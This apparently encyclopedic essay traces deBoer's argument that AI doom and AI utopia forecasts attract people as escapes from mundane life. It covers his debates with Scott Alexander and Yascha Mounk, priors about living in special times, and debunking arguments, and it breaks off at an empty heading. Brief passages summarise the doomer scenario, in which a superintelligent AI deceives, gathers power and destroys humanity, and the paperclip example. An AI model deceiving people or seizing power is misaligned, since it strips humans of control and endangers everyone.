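# Freddie deBoer's claim that predictions of AI doom and AI utopia are escapes from ordinary life

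## The claim and its first versions, 2023 to May 2024

Since 2023, the American essayist Freddie deBoer has argued that two opposite predictions about artificial intelligence attract people for the same reason. Some people expect AI to destroy humanity, and others expect it to abolish poverty, illness and perhaps death. DeBoer's argument, here called the escape claim, is that both groups want a way out of ordinary life and that either outcome would give them one. Critics have disputed the claim on grounds of probability and motive, and in 2026 deBoer offered a bet on the outcome.

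DeBoer writes a newsletter on culture and politics, and has published a novel and books on schooling, social justice politics and mental illness. He has a doctorate in English and describes himself as an old-school Marxist. He is not a computer scientist, and much of his writing on AI is about how people talk about it and what they seem to want from it.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that converses in ordinary language, in November 2022. It gained a million users in five days and a hundred million monthly users within two months (Halpern, *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet*, 2023). Google and Meta soon released their own language models, and Microsoft built OpenAI's into its search engine. *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines* (Hui, 2023) described a mood of enthusiasm and fear, in which newspaper columnists announced the end of education.

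Other forecasts went much further. DeBoer uses the informal word "doomer" for someone who expects advanced AI to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In the usual story, as Thelot (2026) gives it in *The AI Apocalypse*, engineers build a system more intelligent than the smartest humans, and it outwits people by deception, force or persuasion, gathers enormous power and eventually destroys everyone. A booster expects vast benefits soon. DeBoer calls both outlooks "maximalist", so an AI maximalist is anyone, hopeful or terrified, who expects AI to transform human life.

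Two terms from the study of religion, eschatology and millenarianism, also come up in this dispute. Eschatology is a set of beliefs about how the present world ends and what follows it. Millenarianism is the belief that the present order will soon collapse and give way to a perfected one.

### The essays of 2023

DeBoer made an early version of the claim in his 2023 essay *The Eternal Recurrence of Human Hubris*. It opens with late Victorian science. In 1899 the physicist Albert Michelson announced that the important fundamental laws of physics were all known. Six years later Einstein published special relativity, partly in answer to puzzles raised by Michelson's own experiment. DeBoer concludes that we should distrust anyone who believes they have arrived at the end of time or at its culmination. (In 2024 he turned a similar thought into an argument from probability, the Temporal Copernican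 Principle: we should assume that we do not live in an especially important period of human history.) He then turns to the AI of 2023 and to people like Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who had ranked AI above fire and electricity. He grants that the new systems are remarkable and useful tools, but asks why so many people find that unsatisfying and "demand more".

The Victorian example is awkward for deBoer because Michelson wrongly thought that the great changes were over, which is closer to deBoer's own view of technology than to that of doomers or boosters. DeBoer also had not yet fully developed the escape claim. One motive he names in this essay is vanity. He suspects that AI's advocates belittle the human brain because they want to seem godlike.

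Boredom becomes prominent in deBoer's *What's Left for Tech?*, from late 2023. After talking to a class at Northeastern University about the newest iPhone, whose chief selling point was a titanium case, he looked for any consumer technology that could still develop in exciting ways. Phone cameras and screens were already good enough, virtual reality had failed to catch on for decades, and a Mars colony was a distant dream. That left AI, and his subtitle suggests that people are so excited about it because nothing else looks promising. He expects to persuade few readers that AI is not coming to "rescue them from boredom and disappointment". Here he addresses only the hopeful forecast, since the wishes he lists, such as the return of a childhood dog, are for a better life rather than extinction.

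DeBoer linked predictions of AI doom and AI utopia in November 2023, in *Where Are the AI Skepticism Stories?*, which is mainly about journalism. *The New Yorker* had just published an issue on AI, and he complained that no piece in it doubted the technology's ultimate importance. He asked why such doubt was so rare. Several of his explanations have nothing to do with escape. He argued that sensational stories draw readers, that the excitement would fade slowly, so there would be no single day when anyone had to answer for a failed prediction, and that writers fear looking foolish, like someone who wrote in late 2019 that pandemics were a thing of the past.

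DeBoer thinks a psychological reason underlies these professional ones. He writes that the wave of "AI yearning" comes fundamentally from a deeply human desire "to escape the mundane", a point he says he has made before. He calls the mundane the Big Normal, "a long period of more or less static technological conditions" in which basic social life stays as it is. He says the real leap in living standards took place from about 1860 to about 1960 and has been followed by refinements. He returned to the idea under a new name in 2026, in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, where he notes that the share of American household budgets spent on food fell from about 50 percent in 1870 to about 15 percent in 1970, a drop too large to happen again. He thinks many people, even those who are not particularly unhappy, find the Big Normal a terrible disappointment and are desperate for a change,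 which they will accept "in either utopian or apocalyptic form".

That last phrase is the first full version of the escape claim. DeBoer makes the claim in a few sentences near the end of a long complaint about the press. He cites no survey or interview to support it, and he names no one who thinks this way.

### The symmetry of May 2024

Six months later, deBoer moved the idea to the opening of an essay, *Our Dystopian AI Future Isn't Skynet* (2024). He lists what the maximalists expect. Some predict that AI will eliminate poverty, carry us to the stars and end death, and others that it will exterminate humanity. He says these opposite predictions share a basic nature, because under either one "the ordinary grinding work of life will end". He thinks many people find this notion very attractive even if the bad version comes true, and adds in brackets that it may be most attractive in that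 case.

Only paying subscribers can read past the first three paragraphs of the essay. Those paragraphs contain one piece of evidence for the attraction, the popularity of post-apocalyptic stories. DeBoer says people like these stories because they imply a sharp break with the mundane and an end to a "wearying trudge" through a disappointing world.

The comparison with post-apocalyptic fiction is suggestive, but it gives his claim only limited support. Those stories have survivors, and a reader can imagine being one of them, freed from the office and the credit card bill. A taste for the genre might therefore explain some of the appeal of a collapse that people live through, but rather less of the appeal of a forecast in which everyone dies. DeBoer also mentions that he is a fan of the genre. He does not believe the forecast, so a person can enjoy the stories without believing it.

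In the same opening, deBoer makes his own forecast, which is duller than Skynet, the machine network that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. Algorithms already influence what people watch on Netflix and whom they follow on Twitter. He predicts that software will eventually choose what we buy, with our "apathetic consent", and that it could then take over government, bureaucracy and education, perhaps even political or military power. He expects children to grow up with AI nudges that feel less and less like suggestions. So he does not deny that AI could do serious harm, but he objects to predictions of a sudden break with ordinary life.

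This forecast fits oddly with the Big Normal, because even a society that gradually handed its schools, offices and armies to automated systems would hardly have kept its basic functioning unchanged. He says he prefers this forecast to Skynet because it feels "much more intuitively plausible", but a doomer could say the same of Skynet.

### Earlier comparisons with religion

Writers had compared AI forecasts with religious ones long before ChatGPT. The best-known example is Robert Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI", published in a religious studies journal in 2008. It discusses the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who imagined robotics and AI bringing about a "fantastic paradise", a phrase Thelot quotes from Geraci. Thelot extends the comparison to the doomers and describes a millenarian pattern in six stages: a soiled world, a prophecy, a time of tribulation, a moment when human survival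 is at stake, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, flawed bodies and minds make up the soiled world, and the researcher who works out how to give a superintelligent machine human values performs the rescue. Catastrophe and paradise are successive parts of this story, whereas deBoer treats them as alternatives, either of which would satisfy the same wish. DeBoer mainly adds a cause for that wish. His believers want their fairly comfortable world over because daily life bores them, whereas Thelot's begin from a world they find notably bad.

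### The argument in steps

DeBoer never set the escape claim out formally. Put together from the essays of 2023 and 2024, it runs roughly like this:

1. Doomers and boosters disagree about whether AI will be good or bad for us, but they agree that it will end life as people now live it.
2. That life is safe and comfortable by historical standards. It is also repetitive, and no new technology has changed its basic shape for about sixty years.
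3. Many people badly want it to end, including people who are not especially unhappy.
4. They want a break of almost any kind, so a catastrophe can answer the wish as well as a paradise can.
5. People more readily believe and repeat a forecast that answers a wish of theirs.
6. Forecasts of AI doom and AI utopia will therefore be popular whether or not the evidence for them is good.

DeBoer states the first four steps more or less outright but assumes the fifth, which goes from wishing for something to believing it will happen. That assumption is fair for boosters, since wishful thinking is common. It is harder to accept for doomers, who usually report dread, because deBoer has to suppose that a wish underlies that dread. He might be right about some doomers, but his essays give no way to tell which ones.

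The most modest way to read deBoer's conclusion is as an explanation of why predictions of AI doom and AI utopia spread so easily. The central passages of both essays support that reading. In November 2023 he asked where AI yearning "stems from", and in May 2024 he described what makes a notion attractive. His own work also offers competing explanations. Commercial pressure on journalists would produce much of the same coverage without any yearning, and in a later essay he wondered whether the overselling might "literally be about stock prices".

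Some readers will take the argument as a reason to disbelieve the forecasts, and deBoer gives them grounds to. His 2023 rule, never to trust people who think they stand at the end of time, is about what to believe. In *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, his 2024 reply to Scott Alexander, he says in a single sentence that he does not expect "AI Jesus" to arrive and that the desire for it seems to come from "very naked psychological needs". In the May 2024 essay, he doubts that the apocalypse will happen because the systems of the day amounted to "a moderately-clever chatbot or an image generator". But he states this doubt straight after describing the apocalypse's appeal, so a quick reader may well think that the appeal is his reason for it. None of the six steps bears on whether either forecast is true, and whether a motive can ever count against a forecast became the main dispute of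 2025.

DeBoer also advises readers on how to live. He closes *What's Left for Tech?* by saying that we all need to learn to appreciate what we have, in the world as it exists and at the time in which we live. In his reply to Alexander, where he gives this advice most fully, he tells readers to imagine a life they can live with, "where you are, when you are", and to look for transcendence and fun in the mundane, where people generally find them. Much of this would be sensible whatever AI turns out to do, since people who put off living while they wait for AI lose those years either way. But he also tells readers that neither AI nor anything else is coming to save them, which is a forecast and needs its own evidence.

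### The separate case that the technology is weak

DeBoer also makes an argument about evidence, separate from what he says about boredom. In the November 2023 essay he asks for a demonstration of what AI can do today that people cannot do themselves, and he calls the help programmers were getting from it "refinement" where others saw revolution. In *The Eternal Recurrence of Human Hubris* he repeats the linguist Noam Chomsky's point that a child learns from far less data than a language model does. He also argues that a system trained on a vast mass of human work will always return something like its average, and he compares ChatGPT to the most boring person he has ever met. These claims about machines could be true or false whether or not a wish to escape boredom explains why people got excited about AI.

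*The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event* is deBoer's most direct criticism of the doomers. The event is runaway AI, in which a system starts improving itself and quickly reaches godlike intelligence. DeBoer says some huge and sudden development would have to produce four things: self-improvement, superintelligence, intentions of the system's own, and a desire to destroy humanity. He says there is no adequate scientific evidence for such an event, and that nobody has defined it well enough to test, so no prediction of it can ever fail. He calls the utopian scenario "essentially the same prediction", meaning that both outcomes depend on the same unproven leap. This symmetry differs from the one he drew in May 2024, and it would be a real objection to both predictions if he is right about the leap.

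The doomers' best-known argument, however, does not depend on his fourth condition. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example, which Thelot summarises, a superintelligent system has the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips. It uses up the earth's resources, including people, to make them, though it has no wish to destroy anyone.

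## The argument from probability and Scott Alexander's reply, September 2024

The historian Yuval Noah Harari had been predicting that AI would soon bring about the most consequential revolution in history. DeBoer replied in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024) with an argument from probability. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and deBoer allows them another 50,000, for a total of 300,000. He grants Harari a life of 100 years and asks how likely it is that this life overlaps with the most important period in human history, or even with a particularly important one. He calculates that Harari's life covers .33 percent of the total and thinks it a very bad assumption that such a short period is special. The correct figure is 0.033 percent, or one part in 3,000, so the error understates his case.

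The name comes from cosmology, where the Copernican Principle holds that humans do not observe the universe from a privileged position. DeBoer wants writers on AI to assume the same about their own place in history. He calls the idea of living in a special time "an extraordinary claim requiring extraordinary evidence", though he does not say that such times never come.

DeBoer also suggests that Harari, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the blogger Scott Alexander and a dozen or so others ask themselves how far their view of the future comes from a need to feel important. This charge of vanity differs from his escape claim, which is about boredom.

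Two other passages in the essay weaken the calculation. DeBoer complains that people overestimate how many of all the humans ever born are alive today, and gives the real figure as about 7 percent. Counting people instead of years therefore gives a figure some 200 times larger than his 0.033 percent. He also lists inventions from roughly 1830 to 1970, including electrification, sanitation, flight and germ theory, and calls them immensely more consequential than the iPhone. Those 140 years make up less than a two-thousandth of his 300,000. By his own account they were special, but a person who followed his rule in 1900 would have wrongly assumed that they were not.

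### Alexander's three ways of counting

Alexander, a psychiatrist, writes the newsletter *Astral Codex Ten*. *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (Alexander, 2024) begins with what he calls a sanity check. He thinks humanity came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. DeBoer was alive then, and Alexander says the biggest climate shock of the past 300,000 years also came within deBoer's lifetime. If dangers were spread evenly across the centuries, both would be remarkable coincidences.

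The climate example is weak. Clark (2024), in *Fwd*, forwarded the version emailed on 10 September to a mailing list, where Russell Standish pointed out that ice sheets had covered vast areas several times in that period. He also thought the Toba eruption of about 70,000 years ago brought humanity closer to extinction than 1983 did. Alexander calls Toba overrated, but he concedes in a footnote that an earlier warming was larger, though slower, and narrows his claim to "the biggest of the past few millennia". The nuclear example is stronger, because nobody could have come close to blowing up the world before nuclear weapons existed.

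His main argument, loosely based on one by the philosopher Toby Ord, is that the answer depends on what we spread events evenly over. Some events are spread evenly over years. An asteroid is as likely to strike in one century as in another, and there Alexander accepts deBoer's method and gets 0.03 percent. Other events are spread over people. The greatest playwright in history is more likely to live in a crowded century than an empty one, and about 7 percent of all humans are alive now. (The share is nearer 10 percent if we count everyone whose life overlaps with ours at some point.)

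Alexander thinks the chance of an invention in a given period depends on how much technical and economic progress occurs in it, and he treats nuclear weapons, global warming and any singularity the same way. World output rose from about $40 trillion a year to about $120 trillion in deBoer's lifetime, so some 66 percent of all growth in history took place while he was alive. Alexander thinks this measure exaggerates the importance of the present. A new tractor that raises a yield from 10,000 bushels to 10,100 adds slightly more corn than the invention of farming did when it raised a yield from 10 to 100, but the tractor plainly matters less. He therefore prefers a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally and reduces the share of growth in deBoer's lifetime to 20 percent.

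Alexander then allows for the view that technological progress has slowed since the middle of the twentieth century. Economists usually measure this progress with total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. He estimates, by "eyeballing" a paper on it, that 15 percent of its logarithmic growth occurred in deBoer's lifetime, and he uses 15 percent as the prior probability that the most exciting technological advance so far also came then. He called the figure conservative in the copy that Clark forwarded and a best guess in the version on his website.

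These shares depend on where the count starts, which Alexander does not specify. If one tripling of output is a fifth of all logarithmic growth, output has tripled five times, which implies a starting point of about $500 billion a year. A few million people at the beginning of agriculture would have produced far less, perhaps $2 billion. Output has tripled ten times from that level, so deBoer's lifetime accounts for only 10 percent of the growth, though this is still 300 times deBoer's figure.

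### From 15 percent to a singularity

Alexander then moves from the best invention so far to a singularity, which he defines, following the economist Robin Hanson, as a change in the economy as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. If each of those two revolutions had a 15 percent chance of falling in a given modern lifetime, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.85², or about 28 percent, which he rounds to 30. As a check, he notes that the Industrial Revolution was three or four lifetimes ago.

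Two events are a weak basis for a rate, and the check uses only the more recent gap, though agriculture came roughly a hundred lifetimes before industry. The 30 percent also covers any change of that size, from any technology, while many AI maximalists expect a far larger one. Standish made this complaint on the mailing list to which Clark had sent the essay. He took a singularity to mean runaway progress caused by machines designing and producing themselves, and he thought Hanson's definition understated it. The estimate does show that living through an industrial revolution would not be extraordinary, but it is much weaker evidence about godlike machines.

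Alexander gives 7 percent, with a question mark, as the figure for an apocalypse. If the world ended tomorrow, 7 percent of all the people who ever lived would have been alive to see it, about the same as the share born in North America. He acknowledges that this measures how surprised we should be to find ourselves in the last generation if the world does end now, not how likely the world is to end now. Humanity might last for millions of years and include trillions of people, in which case today's population would be a tiny fraction of the whole.

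He suspects the Carter doomsday argument could fill the gap, but is unsure how to do the calculation. The argument starts from a person's place in the order of human births. Suppose you are about the 100 billionth human. If there will only ever be 200 billion humans, a random human has a 1 in 200 billion chance of having your place. If there will be 200 trillion, the chance is a thousand times smaller. Your place therefore seems to favour the short history by a factor of a thousand.

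*Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, a 1994 paper, sets out a reply. A history with a thousand times more people also has a thousand times more chances to contain you. If we count that, the two factors cancel exactly, and we are left with whatever we believed beforehand about the length of history. Philosophers still disagree about whether to count the second factor. If we should, the doomsday argument cannot turn Alexander's 7 percent into a forecast.

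### How much evidence is extraordinary

Alexander cautions against relying too heavily on these numbers. The prior probability of being born in Los Angeles is 0.05 percent, but a person who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should immediately abandon that figure.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction. The new odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A prior of 7 percent means odds of 7 to 93, so evidence with a ratio of 93/7, or about 13, brings the claim to even odds. The last column below shows the result for each prior after evidence with a ratio of 10.

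| Prior probability | Events spread evenly over | Ratio needed for even odds | Probability after a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.033% | years | about 3,000 | 0.33% |
| 7% | people | 13 | 43% |
| 30% | technical progress | 2.3 | 81% |

The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, estimates that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of significance has a likelihood ratio of about 3, and says that statisticians regard 100 as decisive. One such trial would raise a 30 percent prior past even odds. Raising a 0.033 percent prior that far would take seven or eight independent trials, all supporting the same conclusion. DeBoer and Alexander could therefore agree that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence and still disagree about whether this claim is extraordinary.

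However, the three priors do not all concern the same claim. DeBoer's calculation is about the most important period in human history, of which there can be only one, while the kind of revolution Hanson describes has happened twice and could happen again. This difference explains part of the gap between 0.033 and 30 percent.

The Hollywood sign is also an unusually easy case. Seeing it from a maternity ward raises a probability of 0.05 percent to near certainty, because almost nobody sees it from one anywhere else. Evidence about a future technology is rarely so conclusive. Alexander shows that the prior is no reason to stop looking at the evidence, but he offers no evidence about AI in this essay.

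### DeBoer's answer

In *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, deBoer repeats that we are by definition more likely to live in ordinary times than in extraordinary ones. That is true, but Alexander can accept it, because a 30 percent chance of living in extraordinary times is still less than even. DeBoer then objects that, by Alexander's method, people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had just as much reason to think their times extraordinary. They did, and by deBoer's own account most of them would have been right. The objection works only against someone who thinks the present matters more than those decades did. DeBoer believes Alexander thinks this, but the 30 percent estimate does not require it.

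DeBoer puts more weight on the slowdown in growth. He relies on the economist Robert Gordon, whose book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* describes a "special century" after 1870. In a summary for the IMF (2016), Gordon wrote that an American family of 1870 would have been astounded by how their descendants lived in 1970, and that later inventions may never match the breadth of those from that century. He forecast muted growth in productivity and income per person from 2015 to 2040. In Prospect's *the end of economic growth*, he wrote that American total factor productivity had grown since 1970 at barely a third of its rate between 1920 and 1970.

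DeBoer illustrates the point with two imaginary time travellers. The first leaves 1910, in a country of outhouses, blocks of ice and horse carts, where about 15 percent of babies die in their first year and a tenth of households have a telephone. He arrives in 1960, when nearly every home has plumbing and electricity, more than 80 percent of households own a car, 90 percent have a telephone, and infant deaths are down to 2.6 percent. The second traveller goes from 1960 to 2010 and finds better versions of the same things. Car ownership has risen only to 90 percent, and the interstate highways might look unchanged. DeBoer makes a similar comparison with machines, where he notes that the first iPhone and the iPhone 14 are fifteen years apart, as are Sputnik and Apollo 17.

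The contrast is vivid and mostly fair, at least for Americans, but it depends partly on the choice of measure. Infant deaths fell by 124 per thousand births on the first trip and by only 20 on the second. The proportional fall was almost as steep on the second trip, to less than a quarter of the earlier level, compared with about a sixth on the first. DeBoer also uses American households, whereas Alexander's output figures are for the world. A traveller who left South Korea in 1960 would have been amazed by 2010.

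The slowdown is evidence against extending a smooth exponential curve to utopia, which is how deBoer uses it. He concedes that it does not by itself disprove the grander hopes for ChatGPT. But Alexander had already allowed for the slowdown by switching to total factor productivity, which gave him his estimate of 15 percent. A singularity in Hanson's sense also does not depend on a smooth curve, because it would be a break in the trend. Growth was slow for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, so slow growth is a poor reason to rule out such a break. Gordon's forecast still has years to run. American output per hour rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. At that pace it would double in about 33 years, which is respectable growth but far short of a singularity, though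 a single year cannot settle a 25-year forecast.

The two men are also arguing about different sizes of change. DeBoer lists things he thinks will never happen, including faster-than-light travel, uploading minds into computers, free energy and eternal life, though he says he has no particular qualifications for judging them. Yet he expects gene editing to transform many parts of human life within a hundred years, and thinks a large share of humanity could be living mostly in virtual reality within a decade or two. An economic change as large as industrialisation would break no law of physics, so Alexander could be right about the 30 percent even if deBoer is right about everything on his list.

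The essay ends with the appeal to accept ordinary life, with its laundry, buses and credit card points. DeBoer supports this appeal with a theory of happiness that does not depend on his forecast. He thinks people adapt to good and bad changes and gradually return to their usual level of satisfaction, and that they get bored with new technology especially fast. If so, even a real AI revolution would disappoint those who hope it will rescue them from daily life. This is a serious objection to hopes for an AI utopia, but it does not apply to predictions of extinction, which would leave no one to adapt.

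### The hinge of history

Philosophers had already argued over a more exact version of the question. Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", and MacAskill set out to test the idea. He wanted to know whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or save it. As he defines it, the hinge claim is that we are among the very most influential people who will ever live, out of an astronomical number. He measures a period's influence by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then rather than investing them for later.

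MacAskill's prior treats each of us as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. Raising that to one in ten would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim rests on informal arguments about future technology, and he sees no reason they should count for much more than one well-run trial. DeBoer's 0.033 percent is far higher than this prior. But the hinge claim is much bolder than Alexander's, since AI could change daily life as much as steam power did, and steam power did not make its first users the most influential people in history.

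MacAskill regards rapid growth as the best argument against his own view. If the world economy grew at 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10<sup>19</sup> times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth like ours must therefore be brief, and we are living through it. This also counts against deBoer, because even the slower growth since 1970 is extremely unusual in the 300,000 years of human existence. MacAskill accepts that human influence could well peak in the next few millennia, but he sees no strong reason to think that it peaks in our lifetimes.

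Ord objected to the prior itself in comments on an earlier blog version of the chapter. Extinction can happen only once, and so can a permanent lock-in, in which one group fixes its values on the whole future. If either comes early, it cannot come later, so Ord thinks the prior should be higher for earlier times. He suggested a Jeffreys prior, a standard rule for events that have not yet happened. After *n* periods without the event, the chance that it comes in the next one is about 1 in 2*n*. Humans have been around for about 2,000 centuries, which gives 1 in 4,000 for the coming century, close to deBoer's 1 in 3,000. Ord then counted lives instead of centuries. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so *n* falls to 20 and the chance rises to 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent. That hundredfold increase comes entirely from the switch from years to people, which Alexander also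 makes.

MacAskill replies in a footnote that the result depends heavily on whom we count, and that the rule would have placed the most influential people in the past. He also asks why "most influential" should follow a different rule from "funniest". Ord has a good answer to that last point: a very funny person does not prevent a funnier one from being born later, but extinction prevents everything later. Ord's rule is better suited to forecasting extinction, and MacAskill's to ranking people. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, finds MacAskill's definition of influence ambiguous and criticises his arguments against the hinge claim. Philosophers have not agreed on a prior that deBoer could adopt.

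MacAskill addresses the psychological charge, but Alexander barely does. Alexander quotes deBoer's remark about people who need their times to matter, denies having misunderstood anything, and spends the rest of his essay on probability. He never discusses whether he wants a singularity to happen or whether wanting one might affect his judgment.

MacAskill calls the hinge claim "fishy" as well as unlikely. If someone deals a supposedly shuffled pack in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled it, because that would explain the order much better than chance. In the same way, if I conclude that I live at the most influential time ever, bad reasoning is the more likely explanation. He names two biases that could produce it. Events close to us look larger than distant ones, and people who want more done about extinction risk, himself included, may be inclined to overstate the risk. His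 example is Li Si, a Qin dynasty statesman who urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The example is weak because Qin did go on to unify China.

Bias of this kind lowers the likelihood ratio. Suppose everyone in a decisive age would recognize it as one, and one person in ten in any other age would believe the same of theirs. The belief then has a ratio of 10, as in the last column of the table. That barely changes the estimate of someone who starts from deBoer's 0.033 percent, but it takes someone who starts from 30 percent to 81 percent. How much the psychological charge matters therefore depends on the prior that deBoer and Alexander were arguing about. The charge also applies only to the bare conviction that the times are special. Test results for an AI system, or an argument about how engineers train one, would have their own likelihood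 ratios.

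## The argument from motive and the replies to it, 2025

DeBoer had so far aimed the escape claim at people in general. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, published around the start of August 2025, he applied it to writers he named, chiefly Alexander and the political commentator Yascha Mounk. He writes that the excitement about AI rests on "twin pillars", the first of which is a widespread dissatisfaction with modern life. DeBoer thinks people no longer share a picture of an ordinary but noble life, and no longer believe in gradual improvement because institutions are so rigid. The second is the tendency of any conscious being to think its own time special, since each of us experiences the world from its center. He says he is not judging anyone's character, and admits that he has to correct for this tendency in himself.

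Some people expect AI to remake the world and others, including deBoer, do not. A tendency that every conscious being has cannot explain this difference, so most of the explanation has to come from dissatisfaction, which at least varies from person to person.

Near the end of the essay, deBoer says the enthusiasts' talk is "not really about AI at all". He thinks they want release "from this mundane life", from pointless meetings, student loan payments, gritty coffee and, last of all, disease, ageing and death. The wish not to die is different from boredom with a comfortable life, which is how he had explained the yearning in 2023. Nearly everyone has that wish, and a forecast of human extinction does nothing to satisfy it. He writes mostly about boosters and says little about doomers, whose predictions were always harder to explain as escapism.

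The title refers to the tone of the debate. DeBoer finds AI enthusiasts bitter towards anyone who predicts less than a revolution, and thinks people so sure of the future should not need to be so defensive. But anger is weak evidence of a hidden wish, because people who sincerely expect a disaster also lose patience with those who refuse to look at the evidence.

### Alexander and the year 2070

DeBoer's best evidence is Alexander's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* (31 July 2025), about companies that test IVF embryos for genetic risks so that parents can choose among them. Alexander analyzes the tests carefully for thousands of words. He asks whether each company has checked its predictions within families, because a score that works across the population may be much worse at predicting differences between siblings. He calculates that paying $3,250 to cut a child's risk of type 2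 diabetes by 12 percentage points values a life without the disease at $27,000. Then he turns to AI. Doctors diagnose type 2 diabetes at 45 on average, which for a child born now means about 2070. He asks whether people will still be growing gradually older by then and adds, "If not, what are we even doing here?"

DeBoer is fascinated by the sudden drop in rigour when Alexander suggests that ageing might end within 45 years. Alexander gives no argument for this idea and does not seem to notice that it needs one. The criticism is fair, and we would expect such a lapse if the idea came from wishful thinking.

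DeBoer overstates the passage, though. He calls it an insistence that AI will make medicine obsolete, but Alexander was asking a question while explaining his biggest worry about embryo screening, which is that it might not matter. Alexander also says that he wants children despite the uncertainty, and that he has used the screening himself for a possible third child. Someone who longed to escape ordinary life would be unlikely to do this. Alexander may also have left out his argument because the article was about something else, as writers often do.

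### Mounk and the guess that failed

Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, calls the arrival of AI comparable, "at a conservative estimate", to the Industrial Revolution. He describes three kinds of denial. Some articles dismiss AI as incompetent. He replies that chatbots now rival all but the most gifted people in most fields, though he concedes that they make up quotations. Others call a language model a "stochastic parrot", which merely predicts the next word from patterns in its training data. Mounk accepts the description but thinks it is irrelevant, because a machine that does almost instantly what took skilled people weeks will change the world however it works. Still others say that the economic effects are overstated. He answers that firms have to reorganise before a new technology makes them more productive.

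Mounk also guesses at his opponents' motives. He calls attempts to deny a coming revolution "little more than cope", and compares the *New Yorker* writer Jia Tolentino, who had said she never used ChatGPT, to a priest who denounces the railways and is proud of never having ridden a train. But he ends by admitting that he finds it hard to act on what he believes, because he is not a programmer and does not know whom to talk to, and that the articles on AI in his own magazine often get little attention.

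DeBoer answers the three points mostly by saying that Mounk asserts what he needs to prove. He also offers a diagnosis of Mounk, writing that reading the essay is like watching him pace around in a cell, and that the cell is human existence. He then guesses that Mounk probably has AI do most of his writing and feels judged by Tolentino, who does not use it. Mounk called the sentence libellous. DeBoer added a note saying that he believed Mounk's denial but still thought his guess "a perfectly natural supposition" from what Mounk had written.

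Unlike the essay's other psychological claims, this guess had a definite implication about how Mounk worked, and deBoer now accepts that it was wrong. One error does not show that he usually misreads people, but it does show that an interpretation can seem natural to him and still be false. His account of what Alexander and Mounk secretly wish for also relies on inference from tone, and neither man can refute it by describing how he works.

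### Causes and reasons

A contributor to the discussion forum The Motte replied within days, in the *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 4, 2025*. The contributor agrees with much of deBoer's case on the facts and expects human-level AI later than most doomers and boosters do. The contributor also grants that wishful thinking plays some part whenever people make breathless claims about a technology, but calls it irrelevant. If you say your bank balance is €2,000 and I answer that you only say so because you are embarrassed about your spending, my answer doesn't help either of us learn the balance. Similarly, every AI maximalist could be trying to escape boredom and death, and the forecasts could still be right.

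The bank balance example comes from C. S. Lewis, who named this habit Bulverism after an imaginary inventor. In the passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis complains that modern debaters assume a man is wrong and go straight to explaining how he became so silly. He accepts psychological explanations only after the argument has failed on logical grounds. Philosophers call the broader mistake the genetic fallacy, which means rejecting a claim because of where the belief came from rather than because of the evidence.

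DeBoer has a partial defence. As the Motte contributor acknowledges, deBoer does argue that the technology falls short, so he is not simply assuming that his opponents are wrong. Lewis's order is also hard to follow with forecasts. Nobody in 2025 could show that a claim about 2070 was false, so a strict follower of Lewis would have to wait 45 years before discussing the motives behind it. The defence does not cover deBoer's claim that the enthusiasts' talk is not really about AI, because if that were so, they would have made no claim about AI to check.

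Some causes of a belief are perfectly good reasons for it. The philosopher Roger White gives a homely case (White (2010), in *You just believe that because*): he thinks that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. The memory causes the belief and also justifies it. A debunking argument has to find a cause of a different kind. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out its form:

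1. Some cause explains why a person believes a claim.
2. That cause is "off track", meaning that it does not respond to whether the claim is true.
3. The person's belief is therefore unjustified.

If someone flips a coin to decide what to believe, the result doesn't depend on what is true. The same goes for a mother's belief that her son's conduct is admirable, if she would admire anything he did.

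In deBoer's argument, the cause of the belief is the wish to escape ordinary life. One can easily grant that this wish is off track, since people's boredom doesn't depend on the prospects of machine learning. It is much harder to show that the wish explains the belief in the way Kahane requires, which leaves no room for evidence to have played a part. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that doesn't count against relativity. Similarly, if boredom only makes people curious about AI, and they then find good arguments, their belief is justified. Even a successful debunking argument shows only that someone's belief is unjustified, not that the forecast is false.

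The career of Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known doomer, is a useful test of deBoer's claim. Konstantinou's *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* recounts that the young Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence that would fill the stars with "fun and wonder", and that he wrote in 1998 that his first allegiance was to the Singularity and not to humanity. He later decided that such a machine would by default kill everyone. If either utopia or doom would satisfy a wish to escape ordinary life, that wish cannot explain why he moved from one to the other. DeBoer could reasonably answer that it explains why Yudkowsky remained convinced that something enormous was coming. But the change went against everything Yudkowsky had hoped for, so it seems more likely that an argument caused it than a wish.

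### What a motive does to testimony

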